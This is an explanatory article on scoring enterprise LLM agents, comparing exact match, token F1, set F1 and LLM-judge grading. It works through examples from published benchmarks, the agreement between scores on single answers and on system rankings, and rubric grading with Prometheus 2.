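# Token F1 and LLM-judge scores for enterprise agents: measuring their agreement and reporting disagreement

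## Two ways to score an enterprise agent's answer

A large language model (LLM) agent is software in which a language model works through a task in steps. The model plans, calls tools such as a database query or an e-mail client, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey from SAP Labs, compares testing a bare model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions. Much of an agent is its harness, the code that gives the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts the harness and model together as the agent, so the same model in two different harnesses makes two agents, which can earn different scores.

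An enterprise agent works in a company's mail, staff records, support tickets, sales database and code repositories, under rules about who may see what. Most requests are ordinary. *Can LLMs Help You at Work?* (Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents EnterpriseBench, a set of 500 such tasks in a simulated company. One employee asks for a breakdown of the leave days taken so far this year. Another asks for the ticket IDs of the urgent issues that involve them. Someone in human resources asks the agent to e-mail a colleague about a new policy document, and a software engineer asks it to create a code repository and notify the manager.

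The form of an agent's answer varies by task and determines how hard it is to score. The answer to the leave question is a short fact, perhaps a single number. The answer to the ticket question is a list, and an agent may find three IDs but miss a fourth. An e-mail is free text, and many different e-mails would be acceptable. Creating a repository changes a record, and the agent's closing sentence only describes that change. About 65% of the EnterpriseBench tasks are searches, and 30% create, read, update or delete records. The remaining 5% have no permissible answer because the employee lacks the access rights, so the agent should leave them undone.

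### The gold answer, word overlap and the judge

Automatic scoring compares the agent's output with a gold answer, a reference answer that the benchmark's builders prepare in advance. For Vishwakarma and colleagues' benchmark, the builders pulled an employee's records, had a language model pick out the relevant names, IDs and relations, and then created a task whose answer was already in those records. Human experts checked the result. A gold answer made this way can be accurate and still be only one way to word the fact.

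Exact match is the strictest way to use the gold answer. After some tidying of capitals and punctuation, an answer identical to the gold answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. Token F1 gives partial credit for words the two texts share, and lowers the score for gold words the agent left out and for extra words it added. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the task, the agent's answer and usually the gold answer, then either marks the agent's answer correct or incorrect or gives it a number on a written scale (a rubric).

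Suppose the gold answer is "14" and the agent replies, "You have taken 14 days of leave so far this year." Exact match gives 0, and token F1 is low because only one of the reply's eleven words appears in the gold answer. A competent judge would mark the reply correct. Now suppose the gold answer is that full sentence and the agent gives the same sentence with 15 instead of 14. The reply is wrong, but its token F1 is about 0.91 because ten of the eleven words match.

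Published cases closely resemble the invented ones. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran eight language models on four reading-comprehension datasets and scored the answers by exact match, by token F1 and with LLM judges. One question about an American football game had the gold answer "2", and a model replied, "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made." The reply shares no tokens with the gold answer, yet both the human annotator and the judge marked it correct. The judge also made mistakes. Another question asked which profession two film-makers had in common, and the gold answer was "actor". A model listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer, which the judge marked correct but the human did not.

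The label "exact-match F1" conflates two different metrics. If an answer contains one added word, exact match gives it zero, while token F1 only lowers its score. The choice of metric can therefore change which system scores higher. In Ho and colleagues' results on DROP, a dataset of questions that need arithmetic, Gemma 2 9B beats Llama 3.1 70B on exact match (40.4 to 34.2) but trails it on token F1 (49.2 to 50.8). If a column of scores is labeled "exact-match F1", the reader cannot tell which of these rankings to expect.

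The label "F1" is also ambiguous on its own, because the units can be something other than words. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent answers managers' questions from a customer database and cites the supporting records. LLM judges score both parts. They give the value in the answer full credit if it matches the gold value and none otherwise, and they score the cited record IDs by their F1-style overlap with the gold set, which suits a list. An F1 score therefore does not show that a simple word-counting program did the scoring. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with list answers, a judge marks each element right or wrong, and the F1 is calculated from those marks.

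### What each score measures

Token F1 measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with one reference answer, while an LLM judge's grade is an opinion of whether the answer is correct. According to Anthropic, string matching is fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. A model grader can handle free text, but its grades can vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that exact match and F1 are increasingly unsuited to the long, varied answers of modern models, which strengthens the case for judges. The paper also lists faults in judges, including a bias toward longer and better-formatted answers.

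The two scores will seldom disagree when the correct answer is a bare fact with one natural spelling, such as a ticket number, and the agent returns only that. Disagreement is more common when the answer is a sentence, and more common still when it is an e-mail.

Both scores compare texts, so neither can establish whether the agent did the task. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark from Salesforce, has 555 customer-service and other business tasks. For 402 of them, an LLM judge checks what the agent told the user, and programs inspect the agent's actions and the records it left. Across sixteen agents, 650 runs on those 402 tasks, roughly one in ten, passed the check on the reply but failed the task as a whole. In one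 of the benchmark's examples, a customer's $15.50 checkout went through twice. The reply and the order of the steps were fine, but the loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

Vishwakarma and colleagues partly address the problem. When a task changes a record, they read the record back and give that output to the judge. The judge then grades evidence of the change as well as the agent's account of it, but the grade is still subjective.

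### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

Two scores can agree or disagree at two levels. Item-level agreement is how much they agree on which individual outputs are right. System-level agreement is how similarly they rank agents by average score across all tasks. High agreement at one level does not guarantee it at the other.

Suppose agents A, B and C each attempt the same ten tasks. A judge passes or fails each of the thirty answers. Separately, an answer passes on word overlap if its token F1 is at least 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, every disagreement in this example is an answer that the judge passes but that fails on word overlap.

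| | Judge passes | Overlap passes, all agents equally wordy | Overlap passes, only A very wordy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent B | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent C | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Order | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Answers in dispute, of 30 | – | 9 | 7 |

The number of disagreements between the two scores matters less here than which agent's answers they affect. When all the agents are equally wordy, the scores disagree on nine of the thirty answers, but each agent loses three passes, so the ranking stays the same. When A writes full sentences while B and C mostly return bare values, the scores disagree on only seven answers, but six of those are A's, and A drops from best to last.

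Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) base a benchmark for judges on this in *JuStRank*. They point out that item-level tests count a judge's errors but ignore how those errors are spread across systems, so a judge with few errors can still misrank a system it favours. They had 48 judges score 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions, then compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. The judges that did better on an established item-level benchmark did not always rank systems better. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) likewise found that item-level and system-level tests produce substantially different shortlists of judges.

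Correlation measures either kind of agreement. It ranges from 1 (the two scores rise together perfectly) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (one rises as the other falls). Pearson's coefficient measures how close the values lie to a straight line. Spearman's replaces the values with ranks, so only their order matters. In the table, when the agents are equally wordy, the Pearson and Spearman correlations between judge and overlap are both exactly 1, although overlap passes three fewer answers than the judge does for every agent. When only agent A is wordy, Pearson is about -0.65 and Spearman is -0.5.

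Two scores can correlate perfectly even if one is far harsher than the other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore adds a second test based on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on the labels themselves after allowing for chance. Of 54 judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human graders, but only 27 also passed the kappa test.

Some results that look contradictory are consistent once it is clear whether they concern single answers or whole systems. At item level, over 1,288 answers that people had labelled, Ho and colleagues found an average Pearson correlation with the human labels of 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best judge. Two of the researchers did the labelling, with one person to each answer, so the human labels contain some noise too. Word overlap did much better at system level in *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions on Czech, Slovak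 and Ukrainian local knowledge. On its text questions, ROUGE-L, an overlap score that also respects word order, correlated at only 0.48 with human verdicts on single answers but at 0.83 with the human ranking of the models. The paper attributes this to the many proper names in the answers, since matching strings mean more for names than for running prose. Enterprise answers full of IDs and employee names might benefit in the same way. However, the ranking included only a handful of models, and a high rank correlation is more likely to occur by chance when there are few systems.

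Even scores averaged over a dataset can rank models differently. On Quoref, another of Ho and colleagues' datasets, Gemma 2 9B beats Qwen 2 72B on exact match (53.2 to 45.5) and on token F1 (68.8 to 62.3). All three LLM judges score Qwen higher, the strictest by 87.1 to 78.1. One judge belongs to the Qwen family, but the other two come from Mistral and Meta, so bias toward a judge's own model family is a poor explanation for the reversal.

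Judges differ among themselves just as much. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models re-decide 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Item-level agreement with the voters was low for every judge, with a median kappa of 0.22, partly because each contest carries a single person's vote, which is noisy. The judges differed in how closely their rankings of the nine systems matched the human ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a kappa of only 0.27, reversed two of the 36 pairs of systems, while GPT-6 Luna reversed fifteen.

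A good overall correlation can also hide poor ranking of the top systems, which score close together and are usually the ones people are choosing between. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, found that LLM judges struggled to order the strongest systems once the weak ones were removed.

### What hangs on the order

People usually compute these scores to choose between systems rather than to learn about single answers. A company decides which agent to buy, an engineering team decides whether to replace its old model with a new one, and a research group decides which method to publish as the best. These choices depend on how the scores rank the systems.

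In Banerjee and colleagues' results, the top eight agents lie within 2.88 percentage points of one another, and neighbouring agents swap places when the same tests are run again. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first, at an estimated $16.12 for the full set of tasks, and Claude Opus 5 came second, at $191.00. A scoring method that reversed those two would lead a buyer who went by rank alone to choose an agent costing nearly twelve times as much.

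A published ranking spreads the mistake, because other people adopt the winner. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a post from the University of New Hampshire, describes leaderboards that end up ranking systems by how closely they match the judge. Inferior systems can then reach the top and be promoted by industry and academia. Because the leaderboard still looks sound, nobody notices the problem before the next round of adoption.

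## Computing exact match and token F1

The usual way to compute exact match and token F1 comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark in which a system answers a question by picking out a span of words in a Wikipedia passage. The method needs the agent's reply, the gold answer and a few lines of code:

1. Normalise both texts. Put them in lower case, delete punctuation, drop the articles "a", "an" and "the", and remove surplus spaces.
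2. For exact match, compare the two results. Identical texts score 1, and anything else scores 0.
3. For token F1, split each text at the spaces into tokens, which here means words and numbers.
4. Count the shared tokens. A token that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts once.
5. Compute precision, recall and F1 from that count.
6. If the task has several gold answers, score the reply against each and keep the highest score.
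7. Average the scores over all tasks, giving each task the same weight however long its gold answer.

The formulas for step 5 are:

- precision = shared tokens / tokens in the reply
- recall = shared tokens / tokens in the gold answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line simplifies to 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in the reply + tokens in the gold answer), which is easier to work out by hand. If the texts share no tokens, F1 is 0.

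This example uses the leave question again, but with the gold answer "18 days". One agent replies, "You have taken 18 days of leave so far this year." The reply has eleven tokens, including both tokens of the gold answer, so precision is 2/11, recall is 1, and F1 is 4/13, or 0.31. Another agent replies "16 days", which is wrong. It shares only the token "days" with the gold answer, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.50, which is higher than the correct reply's F1.

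F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A wordy reply with precision 2/11 and perfect recall has an F1 of 0.31, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.59. Once a reply contains the whole gold answer, its F1 for that answer depends only on the reply's length. F1 falls below 0.5 when the reply reaches seven words for a two-word gold answer, or four words for a one-word answer such as a ticket number.

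Token F1 also ignores word order. "Priya reports to Daniel" and "Daniel reports to Priya" have opposite meanings but contain the same tokens, so their token F1 is 1.00, while their exact match score is 0.

### Small choices in the code

Normalisation can decide whether a reply passes. Suppose the gold answer is the ticket ID TCK-4821 and the agent returns TCK-4812. F1 is 0 if the code deletes the hyphen, because each ID becomes a single token, but 0.50 if the code replaces the hyphen with a space, because "tck" then matches. Deleting all punctuation also removes decimal points, so a reply of $1,550 counts as an exact match for $15.50 because both become 1550.

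Correct replies can also lose credit. Ho and colleagues describe predictions such as "93.5%" failing exact match against a gold answer of "93.5". *Quasar* (2017), which introduced a question-answering dataset and adopted the SQuAD metrics, reports that human testers lost credit for entering "0" where the gold answer was "zero". An evaluator can add rules that convert number words to digits or put dates in one format. The rules should be the same for every agent, and anyone reproducing the scores will need the code.

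Several gold answers per task allow for some variation in wording. *SQuAD* had at least three people answer each development and test question, and told the later ones to select the shortest span that answered it. It then scored one person's answers against the others'. On the test set, people reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words. For example, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" have an F1 of 0.67. On the development set, F1 was highest for names of people, at 95.4%, and lowest for verb phrases, at 82.4%. These people were copying from the same paragraph, so an agent that writes its own sentences will have a harder time matching a gold answer.

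Extra gold answers can also raise the scores of wrong replies. If the evaluator adds "You have taken 18 days of leave this year" as a second gold answer, the correct reply's F1 rises from 0.31 to 0.90. The F1 of the same reply with 16 in place of 18 rises from 0.15 to 0.80.

Even so, token F1 tracked progress on SQuAD. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 in September 2018, and it reached 95.38 in 2020. The task suited the metric because the answer was always a span that a system could copy, whereas an agent summarising a staff record has no such span.

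### Errors that raise the score and errors that lower it

The table applies the same arithmetic to six invented replies, chosen because token F1 handles each of them badly.

| Case | Gold answer | Reply | Reply is | Token F1 | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 18 days | You have taken 18 days of leave so far this year | correct | 0.31 | too low |
| Wrong number | 18 days | 16 days | wrong | 0.50 | too high |
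| Wrong ID | Ticket 48213 in the billing queue | Ticket 48231 in the billing queue | wrong | 0.80 | too high |
| Negation | The refund is not approved | The refund is approved | wrong | 0.86 | too high |
| Paraphrase | two weeks | 14 days | correct | 0.00 | too low |
| Incomplete gold answer | Maria Lopez | Maria Lopez and Daniel Reed | correct | 0.57 | too low |

Exact match is 0 in every row, although three of the six replies are correct. Changing the pass mark for F1 would not separate the correct replies from the wrong ones, because the two highest F1 scores belong to wrong replies and the two lowest to correct ones.

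A wrong reply can get a high token F1 when the gold answer contains words besides the fact being tested, because the reply may match those words. If the gold answer were just "48213", a reply with the wrong ticket number would score 0. Gold answers should therefore be as short as the fact allows, although a negation needs enough words to show what the agent denied.

The low score in the last row has a different cause. Two people can approve the expense claim, but the gold answer lists only one. An agent that finds both scores 0.57, while an agent that stops after the first scores 1.00. The error therefore penalizes the agents that search most thoroughly, and the only real fix is to correct the gold answer. *ListQA* acknowledges a version of this problem. Each of its gold lists comes from a single Wikipedia table, so a model loses points for supplying a valid item that the table omits.

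Scoring errors caused by wrong numbers are easier to fix. *DROP* (2019), which introduced the arithmetic dataset of that name, defines F1 as 0 when the numbers in the reply and the gold answer do not match. Under that rule, "16 days" and the wrong ticket both score 0. The negation still scores 0.86, and the correct replies score no higher than before. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a mismatch when a correct reply mentions a second number, such as the year.

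### Extracting the answer and forcing a short format

Scoring only the final answer removes much of the penalty on correct replies. The evaluator can tell the agent to put that answer in a separate field or between two markers. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for a very short answer between an opening and a closing marker. The paper uses a language model to grade the response, but the markers would work equally well for token F1.

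With extraction, the correct leave reply becomes "18 days" and scores 1.00. The wrong reply was already short, so it still scores 0.50. Exact match is usually better for extracted numbers and IDs, because a partly correct ticket number is useless.

The prompt's instruction about format can affect the score as much as what the agent knows. On the leave question, an agent that has found the right figure scores 1.00 if the prompt leads it to give a bare answer and 0.31 if it replies in a full sentence. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems for agents and uses a judge to score the question-answering tests, on the grounds that token F1 mis-scores long answers.

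Two agents' F1 scores are therefore comparable only if both agents received the same format instruction. If a benchmark doesn't specify an answer format, the scores will favour agents that give terse answers.

Requiring a fixed format makes the score depend partly on whether the agent follows instructions. *ListQA* gives the example of a model that named three undefeated college basketball teams, with their years and records, but put the tournament results in a sentence after the list. All three results counted as wrong because the scorer reads only the list. This is fair if another program will read the output, since it would also miss the sentence, but harsh if the reader is a colleague. Either way, it helps to report the number of replies with no extractable answer separately from the F1, because the F1 alone doesn't distinguish a formatting failure from a lack of knowledge.

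### Counting list items instead of words

Many enterprise requests call for a list, such as the open tickets for one customer. Set F1 scores these lists with the same formulas as token F1 but counts whole items instead of tokens. Precision is the share of returned items that are in the gold list, and recall is the share of gold-list items that the agent returned.

In an example from *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of questions across sets of privacy-protected records, the gold answer is the two IDs 283 and 285, and the reply is 1, 2 and 283. One of the three returned IDs is right and one of the two gold IDs is present, so set F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2), or 0.40. However, the benchmark's judge prompt calls for a lenient yes-or-no verdict and specifies "yes" for this reply because it is partly correct. The resulting pass doesn't show that two of the returned IDs are wrong and one gold ID is missing.

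Token F1 and set F1 are equal for single-token IDs but can differ for longer items. Suppose the gold list is Maria Lopez and Daniel Reed, and the agent returns Maria Reed and Daniel Lopez. Token F1 is 1.00 because all four names are present, but set F1 is 0 because neither person is on the gold list.

Items still need normalising, and duplicates need a rule, or an agent could get credit five times for returning the same correct ticket. If the gold list and the reply are both empty, the formula divides zero by zero. Scorers usually give that case 1, and give 0 if the reply contains any item when the gold list is empty. The gold list is empty whenever the right response is to return nothing, as in the EnterpriseBench tasks for which the employee lacks access rights. Agents often respond to such tasks with a sentence, so the scorer has to treat "You do not have permission to see these records"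 as an empty list.

*AppSci-Bench* uses an overlap score to grade the customer records that agents cite to support their answers. When the answer is itself a record ID, repeating that ID does not count as citing evidence for it. Without this rule, an agent could earn citation credit just by answering.

### Letting a judge match the items

Set F1 fails when an item has more than one acceptable wording. "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" name the same team, but a program that compares strings will count one false item and one missing item. Judge-matched F1 uses the same formula but has a language model decide which items match.

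*ListQA* first uses a parser to split the gold answer and the reply into separate items. It then measures the word overlap between every gold item and every returned item, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. A judge sees each pair separately and marks it correct or incorrect. Any returned item without a partner counts as incorrect. Precision and recall follow from the number of correct items. In one of the paper's examples, the gold answer lists four prize-winning films, and a model returns three of them plus one that did not win. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75.

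Pairing saves money because ten gold items and ten returned items need only ten calls to the judge, while comparing them in every combination would take a hundred. The paper also reports that judges that see a whole list at once tend to accept it if most of the items look plausible, and pairing avoids this fault.

Human graders marked 3,313 items from 571 answers by three models. F1 computed from the judge's marks correlated at 0.965 with F1 computed from the graders' marks. The judge agreed with the graders on 92.8% of individual items, compared with 89.3% for a simple rule that accepts a pair when its word overlap is at least 0.5. Most of the items were wrong, which makes high agreement easier to reach, but kappa shows a similar gap (0.793 to 0.735). The judge therefore matched the graders somewhat better than word overlap did, though word overlap already worked fairly well once the lists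 had been split and paired.

That small gap on items can still change the order of models. On questions that call for a flat list, with extended reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scores 48.4 with the judge and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 47.1. With word overlap alone, Flash Lite scores 33.2 and 2.5 Flash scores 47.8. Flash Lite scores only 3.8 out of 100 for correct list format on these questions, so it was probably adding sub-points to nearly every item, and the extra words would lower its overlap. The models' knowledge is about equal by the judge's scores, but Flash Lite appears far worse on word overlap because of its layout.

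Workflow steps are harder to match than film titles. In *DRFLOW* (Khondaker, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents must work out a procedure from a company's documents, e-mails and chats, such as how to request new headcount under a fixed budget. GPT-4o matches the agent's steps to the reference steps, and F1 is computed from those matches. To test the scorer, three annotators matched the steps by hand for two agents' outputs on 10 tasks. Average human F1 and judge F1 correlated at 0.883 and differed by 0.063 on average.

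The human labels were less consistent here, with all three annotators agreeing on only 57.2% of the 250 steps, although at least two agreed on 97.6%. The correlation is based on about twenty pairs of scores, from ten tasks and two agents. That is reasonable support for the benchmark's larger differences, such as the ten-point F1 gap between its two main agents on the standard tasks, but weak support for distinguishing between Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, which are within 0.6 points of one another on a 15-task subset.

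Agreement can also be high because the sample is made up mostly of wrong answers. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to compute F1 over the elements of web agents' answers, and human annotators checked 50 of those answers. The judge's F1 was off by 0.075 on average, and its correct-or-incorrect verdicts matched the human ones in 48 cases. In 42 of those 48, both the judge and the annotators marked the answer incorrect. The annotators marked only seven answers correct, and the judge accepted six of them. Seven correct answers are too few to estimate how often the judge would reject correct answers from a stronger agent.

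### How closely word overlap follows human labels

Ho and colleagues' comparison with human labels is the clearest evidence against plain token F1 for single answers. They had to pick a pass mark to compare F1 with yes-or-no labels, and the average correlation of 0.40 comes from a mark of 0.5. Of the five other marks they tried, the most lenient, 0.3, gave the highest correlation, 0.451, while the strictest, 0.8, gave 0.237. This fits the leave example, in which a correct sentence scores 0.31 and would fail any strict pass mark. The weakest of their three judges, the small Mistral 7B, reached 0.653, well above the best result for F1.

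The penalty can differ widely between models. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts, Mixtral 8x7B has a token F1 of 26.1 and Gemma 2 9B has 72.9, while the Llama 3.3 judge gives them 89.0 and 91.9. The models are about 47 points apart on F1 but about 3 points apart on the judge's score, so no constant correction to F1 would bring both models' scores in line with the judge's.

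*CUS-QA* is the main evidence on the other side. Its gold answers average about 20 characters in Czech and Slovak and somewhat over 30 in Ukrainian, and most are short noun phrases, many of them names. The paper did not test token F1, but it tested three close relatives, ROUGE-L, BLEU (which counts shared sequences of words) and chrF (which counts shared sequences of characters). On text questions, the correlation with the human ranking of whole models was 0.73 for BLEU, 0.87 for chrF and 0.95 for a Llama 3.3 judge, with ROUGE-L between BLEU and chrF.

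Those figures are less impressive than they look, because the best model often led the rest by 15 to 20 percentage points, and almost any sensible score would rank a model with that large a lead first. On questions about photographs, the three overlap scores' agreement with the human ranking fell to between 0.55 and 0.76, while the judge's ranking matched it perfectly. On individual answers to the text questions, the correlation with human verdicts was 0.59 for chrF and 0.79 for the judge.

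An evaluator whose tasks mostly return names and IDs, and whose agents differ widely in performance, can put some trust in a ranking of agents based on word overlap, but should be much more careful about using word overlap to grade individual answers. The ranking is also suspect if two agents perform similarly and one gives wordier answers.

### The case for F1

Token F1 still has advantages that no judge can fully match. It costs almost nothing, so a team can score every output after every change to an agent. It is also repeatable, provided that the team keeps the code and the gold answers. When *ListQA* ran its judge five times over the same answers, average scores moved by no more than 0.0017, but 10 to 14% of the questions did not get the same score in all five runs.

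An F1 score is also easy to audit. Anyone who doubts the 0.31 in the leave example can count the eleven tokens and find the two that match. An LLM judge may explain its verdict, but the explanation is also generated text, so someone has to decide whether to believe it.

A confident tone and tidy headings don't raise token F1, and extra words usually lower it, whereas some LLM judges tend to favor longer answers. This makes F1 a useful second measure when an agent's replies are more polished than accurate.

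Exact match can also be combined with an LLM judge. Ho and colleagues accept every exact match as correct and send only the remaining answers to the judge. The results were nearly the same as when the judge graded every answer, and each exact match saved a call to the judge.

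## Grading with a rubric: GPT-4 and Prometheus 2

A reply that fails exact match may be wrong, partly right or just worded differently. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator can have a judge grade each reply on a scale, which is called direct assessment. The alternative is pairwise ranking, in which the judge picks the better of two replies.

At its simplest, direct assessment is a function that takes an instruction and a response and returns a number. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, use a fuller version with two more inputs and one more output:

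f(instruction, response, reference answer, rubric) → (feedback, score), where the score is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

For an enterprise task, the instruction is the employee's request and the response is the agent's final reply. The reference answer is the gold answer, which the prompt presents as an example of a response that scores 5. The rubric consists of a criterion and a description of each score. The judge writes a few sentences of feedback, a fixed marker, and then the score, so a short program can extract the score by finding the marker.

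### A rubric for the leave question

For the earlier leave question, with the gold answer "18 days", the criterion could be "Does the reply tell the employee how many days of leave they have taken so far this year? Ignore length and phrasing." The five levels might read as follows.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | The reply gives the correct total, or parts that add up to it, and makes no false statement about the employee's leave. |
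| 4 | The reply gives the correct total but gets a minor detail wrong, such as the date of the last day off. |
| 3 | The reply gives the correct total alongside a different one and does not settle on either. |
| 2 | The reply gives no total but correctly tells the employee where to find it. |
| 1 | The reply gives a wrong total as the answer, or nothing relevant. |

The answer "You have taken 18 days of leave so far this year" gets a 5 on the rubric, and "16 days" gets a 1. Token F1 ranks them in the opposite order, with scores of 0.31 and 0.50.

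The rubric scores a wrong number stated confidently lower than a reply with no number, because the employee may act on the wrong number. Another evaluator might disagree with this ranking, but the choice is written down. Each level also describes something a person could check in the reply. Labels such as "good" and "fairly good" would leave the judge to decide where one level ends and the next begins.

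A general-purpose rubric can work much less well on this task. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite LlamaIndex's *Prometheus-2 Cookbook* for the scoring of EnterpriseBench. This tutorial, from a company that makes software for querying documents with language models, uses one rubric for all questions. The rubric gives a 3 to an answer that is relevant but contains mistakes, a 4 to one that matches the reference but is less concise, and a 5 to one that is fully correct. Read literally, it gives "16 days" a 3. The correct sentence could get a 4 because it is longer than "18 days", which would narrow the gap between the two answers from four points to one.

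The tutorial's prompt also tells the judge to ignore anything in the reference that the answer omits. An agent that finds three of an employee's four urgent tickets could therefore get full marks. When Vishwakarma and colleagues had people examine one agent's work on 100 EnterpriseBench tasks, 14 of the 69 failures were answers that omitted details such as employee IDs or dates.

Judges do not always follow the rubric, either. In the tutorial's worked example, the judge gives an answer a 4, and its feedback cites missing details, such as the writer's age, even though the prompt includes an instruction to ignore omissions and the rubric reserves 4 for wordy answers. LlamaIndex's commentary attributes the 4 to a lack of concision, which is not the reason in the feedback. Reading a few dozen pieces of feedback before grading a whole benchmark is a quick way to catch this sort of mismatch.

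### How Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus 2

Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus 2 as an open alternative to GPT-4, which many researchers were already using as a judge. They objected to the cost of closed models, the secrecy about their training data and the lack of control over them. They started from two open models by Mistral AI, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, and trained them on two datasets.

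The Feedback Collection, which came from an earlier Prometheus project, has 20,000 instructions. Each has five responses, one for every score from 1 to 5, for a total of 100,000 graded responses. The dataset covers 1,000 criteria, so a model trained on it has to learn to apply whatever rubric it receives. The Preference Collection reuses these responses. It contains all ten possible pairs for each instruction, or 200,000 pairs in total, with the higher-graded response in each pair labeled as better. GPT-4 wrote the feedback in both datasets.

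Five annotators checked 200 of the pairs and found that the feedback matched the stated winner in 99.5% of them. This shows that the explanations were coherent, but it doesn't show that the right response was chosen.

Kim and colleagues trained one copy of each base model on the graded responses and another on the pairs, then merged the two copies by combining their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In the simplest version of merging, each weight in the final model is

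final = α × direct-assessment weight + (1 − α) × pairwise weight

When α is 0.5, this is an ordinary average. DARE-Linear, the variant that worked best overall, takes the changes that training made to each copy of the base model, discards some of them at random, and scales up the rest before combining them.

Merging worked better than training one model on both datasets. With Mixtral as the base, the merged model's grades had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's on three sets of chat responses. The jointly trained model reached 0.595, and a model trained only on direct assessment reached 0.625. Merging two Mistral models that had both learned direct assessment gave no such gain, so the improvement probably came from combining the two formats, though the researchers say they cannot fully explain it.

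### The original results

The paper's most useful test for comparing judges with people uses FLASK, a benchmark with 200 prompts, 12 rubrics and 2,000 responses from four 2023 chatbots. The table gives the judges' Pearson correlations with the human grades and with grades from the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Judge | With people | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before judge training | 0.377 | 0.448 |
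| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, before judge training | 0.420 | 0.483 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.659 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | – |

Training made a large difference, and the small Prometheus 2 came close to Claude 3 Opus, a leading closed model at the time. Every judge in the table agreed more with GPT-4 than with people. Prometheus 2 may do so partly because it learned to imitate GPT-4's feedback, but the untrained models and Claude show the same pattern.

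These 2024 results are for chat responses. The chatbots did not search a staff database or change a record, so the correlations are weak evidence about enterprise agents. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that, on agents' tool calls, Prometheus 2's agreement with a checking program was 20 to 30 percentage points lower than that of general-purpose judges.

### What "Prometheus-2 with GPT-4" means

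Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute their scores to "Prometheus-2 with GPT-4" and to Prometheus-2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The wording is ambiguous because Prometheus 2 is the name of both a set of model weights, which anyone can download and run as a judge, and a way of prompting. The prompt template and rubric format can be used with a different model, in which case the Prometheus 2 weights play no part in the grading.

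In the cited tutorial, LlamaIndex runs the Prometheus 2 weights as the judge. OpenAI's models only index the documents and write the answers that Prometheus 2 grades. A reader relying on the citation alone would conclude that Prometheus 2 graded the EnterpriseBench agents.

The results suggest that the Prometheus 2 weights did not do all the grading. The paper reports one set of scores under the heading "GPT-4 Evaluator" and another under "Gemini-2.5 Pro Evaluator", and Vishwakarma and colleagues use similar headings on the project's website. There would be little reason to publish two sets if Prometheus 2 had produced all the scores.

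Running the template on another model is also common practice. Kim and colleagues did this to get GPT-4's grades, and the Prometheus-Eval software package accepts GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. In an earlier comparison, LlamaIndex gave the same prompts to the first Prometheus model and to GPT-4. However, Argilla, which makes tools for building datasets, warns that the format and quality of the feedback "is not guaranteed if using another model".

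GPT-4 and Gemini therefore most likely graded the EnterpriseBench answers, using a Prometheus-style prompt. If so, the correlations of 0.545 and 0.555 for Prometheus 2 don't apply to the benchmark's scores. GPT-4's correlation of 0.679 is more relevant, although it was measured with one version of GPT-4 on chat responses. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by naming the grading model separately from the prompt template.

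### Choices that affect the grade

For a factual task, the evaluator should nearly always give the judge the gold answer. A judge without access to the staff records cannot determine whether 16 or 18 is right. Even on open-ended chat responses, Kim and colleagues found that a reference answer helped every judge they tested. On FLASK, it raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.616 to 0.679 for GPT-4 and from 0.411 to 0.555 for the larger Prometheus 2 model.

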